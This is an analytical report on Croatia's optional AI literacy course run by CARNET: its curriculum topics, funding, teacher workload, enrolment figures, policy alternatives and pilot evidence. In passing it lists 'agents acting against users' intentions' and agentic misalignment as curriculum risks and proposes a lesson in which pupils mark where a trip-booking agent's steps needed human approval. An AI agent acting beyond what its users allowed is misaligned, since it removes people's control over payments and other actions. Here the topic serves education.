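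Pupils could also decide where a particular system needs human oversight. For the school chatbot about bus passes and absences, it may be enough for someone to read a sample of answers each week. The trip-booking agent needs a person's approval before it pays. CARNET often mentions oversight but does not distinguish between such cases, so pupils could conclude that any human involvement is enough.

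### Academic honesty and copyright

Year 5 pupils discuss whether an AI tool may do their homework for them. They learn the difference between using AI to understand a lesson and handing in its work as their own. In year 6 they practise stating how they used an AI tool, and the teacher sets an example by saying which classroom material is AI-generated. The 2024 secondary edition explained that this statement should include whether AI served as a source or helped with brainstorming, and how the pupil used it.

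Honest use of AI is one of the most consistent themes of the later years. CARNET includes transparency and academic honesty under one fourth-year outcome. It also advises teachers to mark the process as well as the result, including why pupils used AI, how they checked its output and what they contributed themselves.

In the 2024 edition, CARNET also wanted pupils to recognise the limits of software that claims to detect AI-written text. Even a detector that sounds quite accurate can lead a school to punish many honest pupils. Suppose 200 pupils each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 20 of them. A detector catches 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 180, or 5%. If the school punished everyone flagged, 9 of the 25 pupils punished, more than a third, would be honest.

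Fourth-year pupils write and defend guidelines for the responsible use of AI, and school rules are one of the suggested projects. To be useful, a rule has to be more specific than "use AI responsibly". Pupils might write: "You may ask a chatbot to comment on a draft you wrote yourself. Keep the draft, and say at the end what you changed." Other pupils can then look for cases that the rule does not settle, such as translation or grammar correction, and the pupils who wrote it have to revise it.

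Copyright was more prominent in the 2024 primary edition, where CARNET made it one of the three Domain B outcomes in both year 7 and year 8. In the document for secondary years 3 and 4, it is a topic without an outcome of its own. Pupils may use or generate content with AI and discuss copyright in case studies, but CARNET does not separate the two main questions: whether a company may train a model on other people's work, and who, if anyone, owns what the model produces. The second question affects pupils directly when they enter a generated picture in a competition.

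### The EU AI Act's risk classes

CARNET's reading list includes the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The act bans some uses of AI, sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. For pupils, CARNET reduces these categories to "low-risk and high-risk" systems, which it lists for the fourth year without explanation.

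In its advice to teachers on marking, CARNET warns that AI systems count as high-risk if they are used for assessment, admissions decisions or judging the right level of education for a pupil. The classification depends on the system's use. A language model that suggests practice questions poses little risk, but the same model may become part of a high-risk system if a school uses it to mark pupils' entrance exams.

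With only two classes, pupils could miss that the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. One ban covers most software that infers emotions in schools and workplaces. It would be an easy introduction to the subject, because pupils can imagine a camera that alerts the teacher when they look bored.

### How much room each risk gets

In the table, "outcome" means that CARNET expects pupils to be able to do something about the risk, and "topic" means that the risk appears only in the suggested content or activities of Domain B.

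| Risk | Primary 5 | Primary 6 | Primary 7–8, 2024 edition | Secondary, 2024 edition | Secondary 3 | Secondary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or manipulated information | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Privacy and identity | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Bias and discrimination | Topic | Outcome | Topic | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
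| Overuse and over-reliance | Outcome | Outcome | Topic | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Work and democracy | – | Topic | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Environmental cost | – | Topic | – | – | – | Outcome |
| Agents acting against users' intentions | – | – | – | – | Topic | – |

Most of the risks covered concern false information and privacy, which makes sense for children who already have phones. Pupils learn about deepfakes and cyberbullying, but the curriculum does not mention fake sexual images, probably the form of deepfake that can hurt a teenager most. It also leaves out military uses of AI. Third-year pupils assess possible scenarios for the development of AI, so a class could discuss whether people might lose control of much more capable systems, but CARNET does not name any specific scenarios.

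Pupils could learn the risks listed in Domain B without understanding them. A pupil could write in a test that AI is biased, invents facts and uses a lot of water, and still believe a convincing fake video. The third-year list of risks has eight entries and no definitions. Since teachers choose among the outcomes, some classes may learn little beyond the list.

To its credit, CARNET mostly suggests work in which pupils use this knowledge: checking claims, debating, studying real cases and writing rules that other people might follow. In the Cedefop survey, ethical discussions were among the things pupils appreciated most, which is encouraging but does not show whether they argued well or learned much. Pupils can debate whether AI is good for society without knowing how a model works.

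The objection is weakest for false information, privacy and academic honesty, because pupils can practise on real material and see whether they got it right. It is stronger for democracy and the labour market, where pupils can mostly just exchange opinions unless the teacher brings good evidence. It is correct for agentic misalignment, because pupils are given the term but no exercise that uses it. One lesson would be enough to change that. Pupils could read a log of the trip-booking agent's steps and mark the ones that should have required a person's approval.

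## How does a school run the course, and who pays for it?

To start the course, a school needs a willing teacher, the head's agreement and some computers. CARNET provides the curriculum and trains the teacher, but it does not pay for the lessons.

### Joining, and what the school commits itself to

Under the rules that CARNET published in September 2025, a teacher who wants to teach the course fills in an online form and attaches a consent form signed by the head. Teachers at the same school apply separately, partly so that CARNET can keep track of the teaching. A committee at CARNET checks only that the applicant works in a Croatian school as a teacher or other education professional. Applicants get a reply within two weeks, and those who continue the following year do not have to apply again.

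The school itself commits to teaching two years' worth of the course before BrAIn ends, for example the parts for primary years 5 and 6. If the teacher leaves after the first part, the head has to find someone else to teach the second. CARNET mentions no penalty for a school that stops early.

CARNET lets a school teach two years' worth of the course in a single school year, either by teaching one part in each half of the year or by teaching two parts to separate groups at the same time. This could help schools that join late, since they can join until the project's last day. A school that joined in autumn 2028 could apparently still meet its commitment by teaching two groups at the same time.

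Groups have no minimum size and may mix ages, which lets small schools run the course but makes it harder to teach. Suppose a village school puts four pupils from year 7 and five from year 8 into one group and teaches them the year 7 part. A year later the five have left for secondary school and three new year 7 pupils join. The teacher can either move on to the year 8 part, which starts the newcomers in the middle of the course, or repeat the year 7 part, which the other four have already done. With only seven pupils, the teacher can probably set different tasks for each year, but must then prepare two lessons for the same hour.

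Schools may offer the course even in the first four years of primary school. In February 2025, CARNET said it had recommended years 7 and 8 because many AI tools have a minimum age, often 13. It has since written a part for years 5 and 6, whose pupils are mostly under 13. For pupils too young to use a tool themselves, CARNET suggests a shorter version of the course in which the teacher demonstrates the tool and the lessons concentrate on Domain B.

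The rules seem to be the same for 2026/27. On 1 September 2026, Bug.hr reported the same deadline for joining and the same form of the course. CARNET's 2025 answers give secondary years 2 and 3 as the example of a complete course, but that example is out of date. A school can presumably now meet its commitment with either years 1 and 2 or years 3 and 4.

### 277 lessons for a pupil who takes every year

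CARNET sets 35 hours for each year of the course except the last year of secondary school, which has 32. News reports that give 35 hours for every year are slightly wrong. An "hour" is a school lesson, normally 45 minutes. The hours match the number of teaching weeks in the Croatian school year, which is shorter for pupils in their last year of secondary school, so the course takes one lesson a week.

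| Years | Calculation | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 5–8 | 4 × 35 | 140 |
| Secondary 1–3 | 3 × 35 | 105 |
| Secondary 4 | 1 × 32 | 32 |
| All eight years | | 277 |

That is about 208 clock hours, or roughly what a subject with two lessons a week gets in four years. A pupil on a three-year vocational programme could get at most 245 lessons.

No pupil has had all 277 lessons yet. The first who could were in year 5 in 2025/26 and will leave secondary school in 2033. They would need a primary school and a secondary school that both offer every part, and teachers who use all the hours. A school that teaches only the two parts it has committed to gives a pupil at most 70 lessons.

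### What a teacher may leave out

According to CARNET, teachers of secondary years 3 and 4 may choose which outcomes to teach, in what order and how thoroughly. They are supposed to consider what their pupils know and want to learn, what equipment the school has, and what they themselves are competent to teach. In its answers to teachers, CARNET also allows schools to reduce the number of hours or teach only some parts of the curriculum, and sets no minimum for either.

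It makes sense to allow for the teacher's own competence, because a teacher who does not understand retrieval-augmented generation is better off leaving it out than explaining it wrongly. But teachers are then most likely to leave out the newest and hardest topics, and their pupils may have nobody else to learn them from.

Teachers may also cover learning outcomes within other subjects. A mathematics teacher could use the image classifier to teach percentages, and a history teacher could have pupils trace a manipulated photograph to its source. According to CARNET, one of the online sessions teachers run for each other included projects in which pupils use AI to explore local history and climate change.

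Teaching the material this way reaches every pupil in the class, including those who would never have signed up for a lesson on AI, and it needs no extra hour in the timetable. But it takes time away from mathematics or history. Pupils may also never connect a lesson on percentages in October with one on photographs in March, and the two teachers may not know what each other has covered.

### How pupils are assessed

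Teachers choose how to assess pupils and what to grade. In secondary years 3 and 4, CARNET recommends assessing practical work, projects, research and how pupils solve problems. It distinguishes the three kinds of assessment that are standard in Croatian schools. In assessment for learning, the teacher gives feedback while the work is under way. In assessment as learning, pupils judge their own progress. Assessment of learning comes at the end of a period of teaching and normally results in a grade.

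When a team builds a chatbot for the school office, the teacher might point out during the project that all the team's test questions come from the same two documents. The pupils might then write a paragraph on what they would do differently. CARNET wants teachers to grade the process as well as the product, so a team whose chatbot works badly could still get a good grade at the end if it tested the chatbot honestly and explained why it failed.

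Pupils should know the criteria and the timing in advance. CARNET also recommends using AI-generated feedback only for the first two kinds of assessment, with the teacher supervising. A chatbot may therefore comment on a draft, but the teacher should decide the grade.

This approach suits project work, but it makes grades hard to compare. A pupil could earn a 5, the top grade in Croatia, for building and testing a working prototype or for giving a good talk about deepfakes. A university or employer would have to ask what the pupil did.

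### Who teaches it, and with what training

CARNET recommends informatics teachers but accepts teachers of any subject, as well as school pedagogues and other specialists. Several teachers may share a group. For example, an informatics teacher could teach the lessons on data and prototypes, and a Croatian-language teacher could teach those on false information. Sharing is probably the best arrangement for a course with two such different halves, if the school can spare both teachers.

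CARNET required teachers in the pilot to attend at least one training session, which could be a single webinar. For regular teaching, it says only that training is available, so teachers may no longer have to attend. One webinar could give a confident informatics teacher some ideas for lessons, but it could not prepare a language teacher to explain AI agents, model cards and measures of error.

For the pilot, CARNET prepared four webinars and two workshops for teachers who wanted more training. The webinars covered the history of AI, tools for everyday use, teaching with AI, and ethics. The workshops, on classroom strategies and on creating teaching materials with AI, took place in person in Zagreb, Osijek, Rijeka, Split and Varaždin. The handbooks, presentations and webinar recordings are still online. Anyone who works in a school can attend the training without applying to teach the course.

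Since autumn 2025, teachers have also been training each other. CARNET's *Public call for participation in the „Teachers for Teachers” training program* (2025) invited people who had taught the course to run webinars, panels and online workshops for colleagues. Suggested topics included examples of good lessons, problems in running the course, pupils' and teachers' motivation, and teachers' confidence or lack of it. CARNET scheduled twelve sessions between 26 November 2025 and 20 May 2026, alternating between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. The alternating times probably help because many Croatian schools teach in morning and afternoon shifts.

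CARNET reports on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform that these sessions have had 2,028 participants, far more than the 370 or so people who teach the course. Some were probably teachers who attended more than once, and others may have come only out of curiosity about AI. The project had also held 27 of 70 planned training activities, and 427 education professionals had taken part in professional development, against a target of 300. These figures measure attendance and do not show whether teachers could explain a concept such as a false positive afterwards.

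### Materials and the overview of tools

Teachers in the pilot had the curriculum and training handbooks, but no ready-made digital lessons for pupils. CARNET planned to produce these after revising the curriculum, focusing on topics with little existing material in Croatian. Since the revised edition came out only in April 2026, teachers in the first regular year probably didn't have them either. CARNET does not require teachers to create materials, but the course still needs enough for 35 lessons. According to Cedefop, the plans for 2025/26 also included updated materials and a community of practice, a network in which teachers share what works.

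In 2026 CARNET added an overview of AI tools, with notes on using them in class. A teacher who wants pupils to train an image classifier or make a short video can use it to see what kinds of tool exist. CARNET presents the overview as an orientation, and teachers still have to check each tool themselves. In the document for secondary years 3 and 4, CARNET tells them to study a tool's features, terms of use, privacy settings and suitability for the pupils' age before using it.

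Reading the terms of each tool is a lot to ask of an individual teacher, since the terms can run to many pages and the company may change them during the school year. Every teacher who uses the same tool also has to read the same terms. CARNET could save teachers much of this work by properly reviewing a few common tools and dating each review, though that would bring it closer to the official endorsement it has avoided.

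Outside the project, CroAI has published a free digital handbook with 28 chapters, 88 ready-made prompts and examples from Croatian schools, as reported in Bug.hr's *Praktični vodič za nastavnike*. It includes instructions on which data teachers should never enter into an AI tool. The handbook covers AI in teaching generally, so it overlaps with the course but is not a textbook for it.

### What the 16 million euros pay for

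BrAIn has a budget of 15,993,222 euros. The EU provides 85% of it, about 13.6 million euros, through the European Social Fund Plus, which supports employment, education and social inclusion. The Croatian state budget provides the other 15%, about 2.4 million euros.

This money funds a project that CARNET divides into four strands. One, education and research, includes the curriculum, teacher training and the wellbeing study. The other three are the technical work on recommendations, the school network and cybersecurity. CARNET's description of the project gives the total but not the amount for each strand, so the cost of the curriculum is unclear.

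In June 2026, CARNET's *Nabava specijalizirane infrastrukture za umjetnu inteligenciju* (2026) invited bids for a high-performance computing platform for BrAIn, at an estimated 1.976 million euros before VAT, or about 12% of the whole budget. The platform is for demanding computing in science, education and infrastructure, and does not include laptops for classrooms.

When teachers asked how the course is financed, CARNET answered that the project budget has no money for teaching it. Nor does the project plan to equip schools. The costs divide roughly like this:

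| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising the curriculum | BrAIn |
| Teacher training | BrAIn |
| Digital teaching materials | BrAIn |
| Teachers' time in lessons | The state, through normal salaries, if the head counts the hours |
| Computers, robots and other devices | The school or the local authority that runs it |
| Paid AI tools | The school, apart from the Copilot licences that CARNET offers for staff |

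Paying for the lessons would not be very expensive. If a lesson costs roughly 25 euros in salary and contributions, which is an assumption, a group's 35 lessons cost 875 euros a year. One group in each of 240 schools would cost 210,000 euros a year, about a ninth of the estimated price of the computing platform. CARNET does not explain why the budget leaves this cost out. The most likely reason is that the state already pays teachers' salaries, and a project that paid for the same hours would be paying twice. Leaving the cost out is reasonable as long as the hours are part of the teacher's paid work.

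Pupils need computers and a decent internet connection. CARNET also recommends microcontroller boards (small programmable circuits), robots and other devices for practical work, but pupils can meet the outcomes for secondary years 3 and 4 without them. A school that already has a robotics club can offer livelier lessons than one whose pupils share ten old computers, and the project does nothing to reduce that difference. Many free versions of AI tools limit how much each person can use them, so a class may reach the limit halfway through a lesson.

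### Whether the lessons count as work

The ministry's 2019 rulebook on primary school teachers' weekly duties (*Pravilnik o tjednim radnim obvezama ucitelja i strucnih suradnika u osnovnoj skoli*) counts extracurricular activities as direct work with pupils. A full-time history teacher, for example, has a 40-hour week that includes 24 hours of such work. If regular classes and other duties take up 23 of those hours, the AI group fills the remaining one. If they take up all 24, the head has to move another duty to a colleague, pay overtime or rely on the teacher's goodwill.

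Secondary schools have a separate rulebook. When teachers asked whether the 35 hours were part of their normal workload or counted as extra teaching, CARNET confirmed only that extracurricular activities are part of a teacher's duties, and otherwise referred them to the ministry's rules and their head. A secondary teacher who wants to offer the optional subject should therefore settle this with the head before signing up.

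A teacher who gets no credit for the lessons and spends an hour preparing each one would teach for about 26 hours and prepare for 35 in the first year, which adds up to a week and a half of full-time work. A second group would add another 26 hours of teaching. According to CARNET, two groups count as two hours a week, but the school has to agree on the details.

Teachers asked CARNET whether a second group would count, whether they would earn points towards promotion, whether schools would get equipment or paid licences, and whether they had to make their own digital materials. CARNET awards no promotion points. It issues certificates to teachers who ask for them after doing the work, and other agencies decide what the certificates are worth. By contrast, a teacher who gives a session in the "Teachers for Teachers" series receives a certificate for a state-level lecture. An hour spent telling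 colleagues about the course may therefore help a teacher get promoted more than a year of teaching it.

### Different courses under one name

The loose rules suit a course without its own teaching budget. A school can begin with whoever is interested, use the computers it has and leave out what it cannot teach. If CARNET required an informatics specialist, a full 35 hours and a set list of outcomes, some schools would no doubt offer a better course, but others would offer none. CARNET has stated this choice openly, writing in April 2026 that its goal was "not uniform implementation, but meaningful and relevant teaching".

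The drawback is that it is hard to tell from the course's name what a pupil has learned. An informatics teacher might use all 35 lessons and have pupils build a chatbot, while a language teacher at another school might spend 12 lessons on deepfakes, privacy and essay rules. Both would be following the curriculum as CARNET intends, and both would enter the same full title in the electronic class register.

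The second course is not necessarily worse, since twelve good lessons on checking information may help a sixteen-year-old more than a chatbot that the teacher mostly built. But parents, the next teacher and anyone who studies the results cannot tell which of the two a pupil took. A teacher who takes over pupils in the third year needs to know whether they have ever trained a model, and cannot tell just from knowing that they took the course.

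CARNET could fix much of this without making the course compulsory or rigid. Teachers could record which outcomes they covered and in how many lessons, which would take a few minutes at the end of the year. CARNET could also choose three or four outcomes for every group to cover, such as checking a generated claim, protecting personal data and deciding when a person must approve an AI system's action. That would leave most of the 35 lessons free. Requiring more would be hard to justify while some teachers may be giving the lessons in their own time.

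## How many pupils does the course reach, and who is left out?

About 5,455 pupils took the course in 2025/26, roughly one in 42 of those in the year groups for which CARNET then recommended it. The extension to all secondary year groups meant about 70,000 more pupils could take it. There seems to be no published count yet of how many took it in autumn 2026.

### The published counts

The figures from 2026 do not agree with each other.

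| Source | Date | Primary schools | Secondary schools | All schools | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hina | February 2026 | 147 | 93 | 240 | 5,455 | – |
| Council of the European Union | May 2026 | – | – | 240 | nearly 5,200 | over 400 |
| CARNET, EU platform | Undated | – | – | 240 | – | 370 |
| Poslovni dnevnik | September 2026 | 121 | 84 | 205 | – | – |

Poslovni dnevnik reports that 121 primary and 84 secondary schools taught the course in 2025/26. On the same day, Bug.hr gave the same numbers as the total "so far". If 240 schools were teaching the course in February, the total by September cannot be only 205. The numbers make more sense as counts for a single school year, but nobody has explained why they are lower than February's by 26 primary and 9 secondary schools.

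The ministry may have counted all schools that had joined BrAIn, and CARNET only those that taught the course. CARNET lets teachers join the project without teaching the course, and says that a school with too few interested pupils can still take part. *Generative AI and the Croatian Educational System* also appears to count sign-ups in its earlier figures, which show 248 schools but only a little over 1,000 pupils, or about four per school. Alternatively, about one in seven schools may have started the course in the autumn and stopped before the summer.

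The fall from 5,455 pupils to "nearly 5,200" is also unexplained. Some pupils may have dropped out, or officials may have used figures from a different date. The difference hardly affects the shares below, which use the higher figure.

It matters more that none of these counts shows how much each pupil was taught, which could be 35 lessons or five.

### One school in six, one pupil in forty

Croatia had 449 secondary schools at the start of 2025/26, according to *Upper Secondary Schools, End of 2024/2025 School Year and Beginning of 2025/2026* (2026) from the national statistics office, Državni zavod za statistiku. The office's *Osnovne škole, kraj šk. g. 2024./2025 i početak šk. g. 2025./2026* (2026) gives 891 primary schools at the end of the previous school year and notes that the number barely changed afterwards.

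| | Schools in Croatia | With the course, February count | With the course, September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 891 | 147 (16.5%) | 121 (13.6%) |
| Secondary | 449 | 93 (20.7%) | 84 (18.7%) |
| Together | 1,340 | 240 (17.9%) | 205 (15.3%) |

The same statistics give much larger totals, 775 secondary and 2,025 primary schools, which would make the course look rarer than it is. The office counts a *gimnazija* and a vocational school in the same building as two schools, and counts village branches of primary schools separately. A head who signs CARNET's form normally runs all of these as one school, so 449 and 891 are the better totals to compare against.

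The course reaches a far smaller share of pupils than of schools. In 2025/26, CARNET recommended it for primary years 5 to 8, which had 150,025 pupils, and secondary years 2 and 3, which had 79,991. The 5,455 participants were 2.4% of the pupils in those years.

The share is low for two reasons. About 82% of the country's eligible pupils went to schools that did not offer the course, and the 240 schools that did offer it had only 23 pupils on it on average. An average Croatian school has about 170 pupils in the recommended years, so if the participating schools were of average size, about 13% of their eligible pupils took the course. The other 87% either did not want to take it or could not get a place.

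Getting more schools to join would therefore help a lot, but even if all 1,340 schools offered the course and each attracted 23 pupils, it would reach about 30,000. About 200,000 others in the recommended years would still not take it.

The yearly share understates how many pupils will have taken the course by the time they leave school, because different pupils can take it in different years. If 5,455 pupils took it every year and each took only one of the eight parts, about 14% of each generation would get one year of the course. If each pupil stayed for two years, as CARNET intends, the share would be about 7%.

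### What "all year groups" does to these numbers

Adding the first and fourth years of secondary school increases the number of pupils the course is meant for by about 69,700, from roughly 230,000 to 300,000, based on 2025/26 enrolment. If the number who sign up stays the same, the share taking the course will fall from 2.4% to 1.8%. To keep the share at 2.4%, schools would have to enrol about 1,650 more pupils.

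The fourth year adds fewer pupils than the first because many vocational programmes end after three years. In the schools that the Croatian Bureau of Statistics classes as industrial and crafts schools, 9,489 pupils were in the third year and only 198 in the fourth.

Even if the number of pupils doubled every year until BrAIn ends, the course would reach only about 44,000 in 2028/29, or 15% of the pupils it is meant for.

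### How a voluntary course selects its pupils

A school can offer the course only if a teacher volunteers, because neither pupils nor parents can sign a school up. Pupils at a school with no volunteer therefore miss out, even if many of them want to take the course. The 370 teachers CARNET counted are fewer than one in a hundred of those working in Croatian schools.

The ministry told Hina that teachers of IT, mathematics and vocational subjects most often give the lessons. CARNET is right to invite teachers of other subjects too, but few seem to have accepted. A school is probably less likely to offer the course if its only informatics teacher already has a full timetable or travels between two schools.

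Equipment may be less of an obstacle than expected. An earlier national programme, e-Schools, equipped schools across the country and trained their teachers in digital skills, according to *Generative AI and the Croatian Educational System*. Finding a time when the computer room is free may be a bigger obstacle for the group.

Finally, a pupil has to want an extra lesson and be able to stay for it. A twelve-year-old whose only bus home leaves right after the last regular lesson may have to miss it. A pupil who is failing mathematics may need the hour for extra help. Cedefop reported that some of the vocational pupils in the pilot had trouble seeing what AI had to do with their field, and pupils who already think it has little to do with theirs will probably not sign up.

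Parents also influence who signs up. A mother who works with AI may tell her son to join, while other parents may never hear of the course. The pupils who take it therefore probably include many who would have learned about AI anyway. The lessons would be more useful to pupils who use a chatbot every day without knowing that it can invent facts, but those pupils may not realise they need them.

### Girls, vocational pupils and small counties

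The published counts do not break pupils down by sex, county or family background. There is some reason to expect more boys than girls. In England, where pupils can drop computer science at 14, girls are only about a fifth of those who take the exam at 16. The Croatian course might attract a larger share of girls, because half of it concerns privacy, false information and the effects of AI on society, and a pupil can complete it with very little programming. A school loses this advantage if it advertises the course as a computing club.

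The balance of girls and boys on the course also depends partly on which types of secondary school offer it, not just on which pupils choose it. In 2025/26, girls were 63% of *gimnazija* pupils but only 31% of pupils in industrial and crafts schools.

Vocational pupils as a group do not seem to be missing out. *BrAIn*, a presentation by Dobrić for Cedefop's Croatian partner, reports 1,555 pupils and 110 teachers in 60 vocational schools for 2025/26. If these pupils were all in the second and third years, they were about 2.8% of the vocational pupils in those years, slightly more than the national share for the course as a whole. But vocational pupils include both future computer technicians and future hairdressers, and the total could hide a large difference in how many from each group take the course.

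The national totals do not show whether the course reduces regional disparities, which CARNET describes as one of BrAIn's aims. Lika-Senj, the county with the fewest pupils, had 1,501 in primary years 5 to 8. At the national rate of 2.4%, about 36 of them would be on the course. Two teachers could easily account for all 36, and if both moved away, the county's primary schools would no longer offer the course. The City of Zagreb had 30,481 pupils in the same years, so losing two teachers would have little effect on the course there.

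CARNET could answer much of this question without new research. It already registers each teacher with their school, so it could publish the number of schools and pupils by county every year. It could also count girls and boys by adding one question to a form.

### Lorena Barić's "AI gap"

Lorena Barić of CroAI warned of an "AI gap", which she linked to uneven teaching and differences in support and equipment. She told Hina that all pupils should have equal opportunities wherever their school is, and that only coordinated action by the state, schools, companies and associations could prevent the gap.

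Her main concern was preparing teachers, which she considered a bigger challenge than the content of the curriculum. She said one well-trained teacher can influence dozens of pupils a year. CroAI runs a teacher training programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the numbers support her. With 23 pupils per participating school, finding one more willing teacher usually matters far more than adding a topic to the curriculum.

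Barić also said that basic AI literacy should become part of "the general culture of modern education". This is hard to reconcile with a course that 2.4% of pupils take. Access to general education, such as learning to read a map or understand percentages, should not depend on whether a teacher volunteers.

The word "gap" may overstate how much difference the course itself makes. A pupil who misses it can learn from another teacher, a parent or a good video how to check a chatbot's answer, and one who takes it may have had only a few lessons. The gap would be widest for pupils who have no such help, and adding schools to CARNET's list would not necessarily reach them.

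### Optional, compulsory or part of other subjects

Croatia could teach AI as an optional course, as a compulsory subject or within existing subjects. The table compares these options, assuming groups of 20 for the compulsory versions and, as before, that a lesson costs 25 euros in salary.

| Design | Pupils a year | Lessons per pupil a year | Salary cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, as in 2025/26 | 5,455 | Up to 35 | 0.2–0.3 million euros |
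| Compulsory in all eight years | About 300,000 | 35 | About 13 million euros |
| Compulsory in primary year 8 only | About 38,000 | 35 | About 1.6 million euros |
| Five lessons within Informatics, primary years 5 and 6 | About 74,000 | 5 | None for extra lessons |

#### The case for an optional course

An optional course can start and change quickly. CARNET needed only about two years to rewrite or add to most of the 2024 edition. If Croatia had made that edition compulsory, schools would have had to retrain many teachers for a course that was soon out of date.

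Changing the compulsory timetable takes much longer. Vocational schools began introducing a new set of general subjects in the first year in 2025/26. These subjects will not reach fourth-year pupils until 2028/29, or a year later in health and social care. A list of AI topics written at the start would look dated by the end.

The teachers and pupils have also chosen to take part. A teacher who volunteers will probably prepare better than one assigned by the head, and a group of interested pupils can build a chatbot that a larger, bored class would not finish. The freedom CARNET gives teachers works best when they care about the subject.

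The optional course is therefore good for developing lessons and for pupils who want to go further, but it does nothing for those who never sign up, however much the curriculum improves.

#### The case for a compulsory subject

A compulsory subject reaches pupils who would not choose it. This is a strong argument for making lessons on AI compulsory, because the technology affects pupils whether or not it interests them. A pupil who does not care how a model works can still be fooled by a faked video or paste a friend's secrets into a chatbot.

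It would also solve several problems that the optional course leaves to each school. The lessons would have a fixed place in the timetable, so pupils with an early bus would not miss them, and teaching them would count as part of the teacher's paid work. Secondary teachers would know what new pupils had already learned, and the ministry could test them on it.

Croatia has too few teachers to give the course to every pupil. Teaching all 300,000 pupils in groups of 20 would take about 15,000 lessons a week, which is full-time work for some 750 teachers if each gives 20 lessons. About 370 people teach the course now, most of them probably for one or two hours a week. If the ministry made it compulsory next year, many pupils would get a teacher who had attended a webinar and was learning the material shortly before teaching it. Schools would also have to cut an hour of something else each week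 or lengthen the timetable by an hour.

A single compulsory year is much more realistic. Primary year 8 would be a sensible choice. Its pupils are mostly 13 or 14, old enough for many of the tools, and because secondary school is not compulsory in Croatia, it is the last year in which the state can count on reaching nearly everyone. About 95 full-time teachers could cover it, and they would cost about a tenth of BrAIn's total budget each year.

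Pupils would take the course in only one of eight school years, and they would start late, since many have used chatbots for years by the age of 13. They would have no further lessons when they choose a degree or start work.

#### The case for teaching AI within other subjects

Croatia could teach the basics of AI in Informatics, which has been compulsory in primary years 5 and 6 since 2018/19, with two lessons a week. Pupils can choose it in the other primary years. In secondary school, *gimnazija* pupils normally take it for at least one year, or longer in the science and mathematics programme, while vocational schools vary a good deal. The plan the ministry described in February concerned only the optional AI course, not the status of Informatics.

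Years 5 and 6 had 73,930 pupils in 2025/26, more than thirteen times as many as took the AI course at any age. Five of the 70 Informatics lessons in each of those years would be enough for the fruit-and-vegetable classifier, a lesson on invented answers, one on personal data and a little practice. The subject already covers programming, digital literacy and online safety, so the lessons would fit in fairly easily. The teachers have computers and at least some technical background, and CARNET would not have to persuade them to volunteer.

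In February 2025, CARNET told teachers that a school could build the course into Informatics (CARNET, 2025). Currently, each teacher decides whether to do this. If the ministry instead added a few AI outcomes to the Informatics curriculum, every pupil in years 5 and 6 would meet them. Hungary takes this approach, teaching the foundations of AI in years 5 and 11 through its national curriculum for digital culture (OECD, *Digital Culture Curriculum*, 2025).

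Teaching AI in several subjects would let pupils see history, biology and language teachers each question an AI tool's answer with knowledge that a general AI course cannot provide. This approach is also the easiest to neglect, so at least the basics need one subject and one teacher who must teach them.

Five lessons a year in Informatics would teach every pupil the basics, and the optional 35-lesson course would serve those who want more. The optional course would still be needed, because no class could build and test a chatbot in five lessons, let alone learn about agents. This arrangement would cost little and could begin before Croatia had trained hundreds of new teachers, so it is a better next step than a compulsory subject in every year.

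It would work less well for older pupils. What an eleven-year-old learns about AI will be partly out of date by the time they are sixteen, and many of the vocational pupils who leave school after three years may have had no Informatics since primary school. The ministry would have to find a few lessons for them elsewhere, perhaps in Croatian, which all pupils take, or in the workshop. An apprentice electrician, for example, could check a chatbot's wiring advice against the manual before following it.

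## What did the pilot show?

Most of the teachers who answered a survey after the pilot wanted to keep teaching the course, and vocational pupils mostly liked it. Teachers also told CARNET about the difficulties they had, and CARNET used their advice to revise the course. There seems to be no published test of what pupils knew before and after the course, so how much they learned is still unknown.

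The evidence from 2024/25 consists of the teacher survey, a survey of 135 vocational pupils, and action research, in which 27 teachers studied and adjusted their own teaching as they went.

### Who took part

CARNET recruited its pilot schools through a public call, so all of them had chosen to take part. According to Cedefop, they included 53 vocational schools, with 68 teachers and 1,018 pupils. Cedefop gives no figures for primary schools or *gimnazije*. If the early count of just over 1,000 pupils across all school types refers to the pilot year, it is probably much too low, because vocational pupils alone would make up nearly all of it.

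The vocational figures can be compared with those that Dobrić gives for the following year:

| Vocational schools | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 53 | 60 | +13% |
| Teachers | 68 | 110 | +62% |
| Pupils | 1,018 | 1,555 | +53% |

Most of the growth came from schools adding teachers to the course, not from new schools. This is a good sign, because some of the new teachers had probably watched a colleague teach the course for a year before joining and would have known if it was going badly.

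CARNET let schools shorten and adapt the course during the pilot, so the pilot did not test one fixed version. At the Vidici primary school in Šibenik, for example, an art teacher and an informatics teacher run the activity. They started with years 7 and 8 in the pilot and added years 5 and 6 a year later. The school says the programme was well received and has since become part of other school projects, but it reports no results for pupils.

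### What teachers reported

Cedefop reports that three quarters of teachers surveyed after the pilot told the organisers that pupils' interest in AI was high or exceptional. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pupils had volunteered for an extra lesson and a quarter of teachers still rated their interest lower than "high". The teachers were also judging interest by observing the class, and quiet pupils are harder to judge than talkative ones.

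More than 90% of the teachers who answered the survey said they would continue in 2025/26. Cedefop does not say how many answered or what share of all pilot teachers they were, so the figure for all pilot teachers could be quite different. Suppose 100 teachers taught the course, 60 answered, and 55 of those planned to continue. The survey result would be 92%. If only 20 of the 40 who did not answer planned to continue, the share among all 100 would be 75%.

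Another reason to discount the 90% is that the schools had already committed to teaching two years' worth of the course. Many teachers were therefore saying they would do what their school had already agreed to do, though not necessarily that soon. Dobrić also words the result more loosely than Cedefop, as teachers planning to continue "AI-related activities", which could mean using a chatbot in a geography lesson.

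What teachers did after the pilot would be better evidence. The vocational figures are consistent with nearly all of the 68 teachers staying, but equally consistent with 20 leaving and 62 others joining. CARNET could use its register of teachers to find out how many pilot teachers taught the course again.

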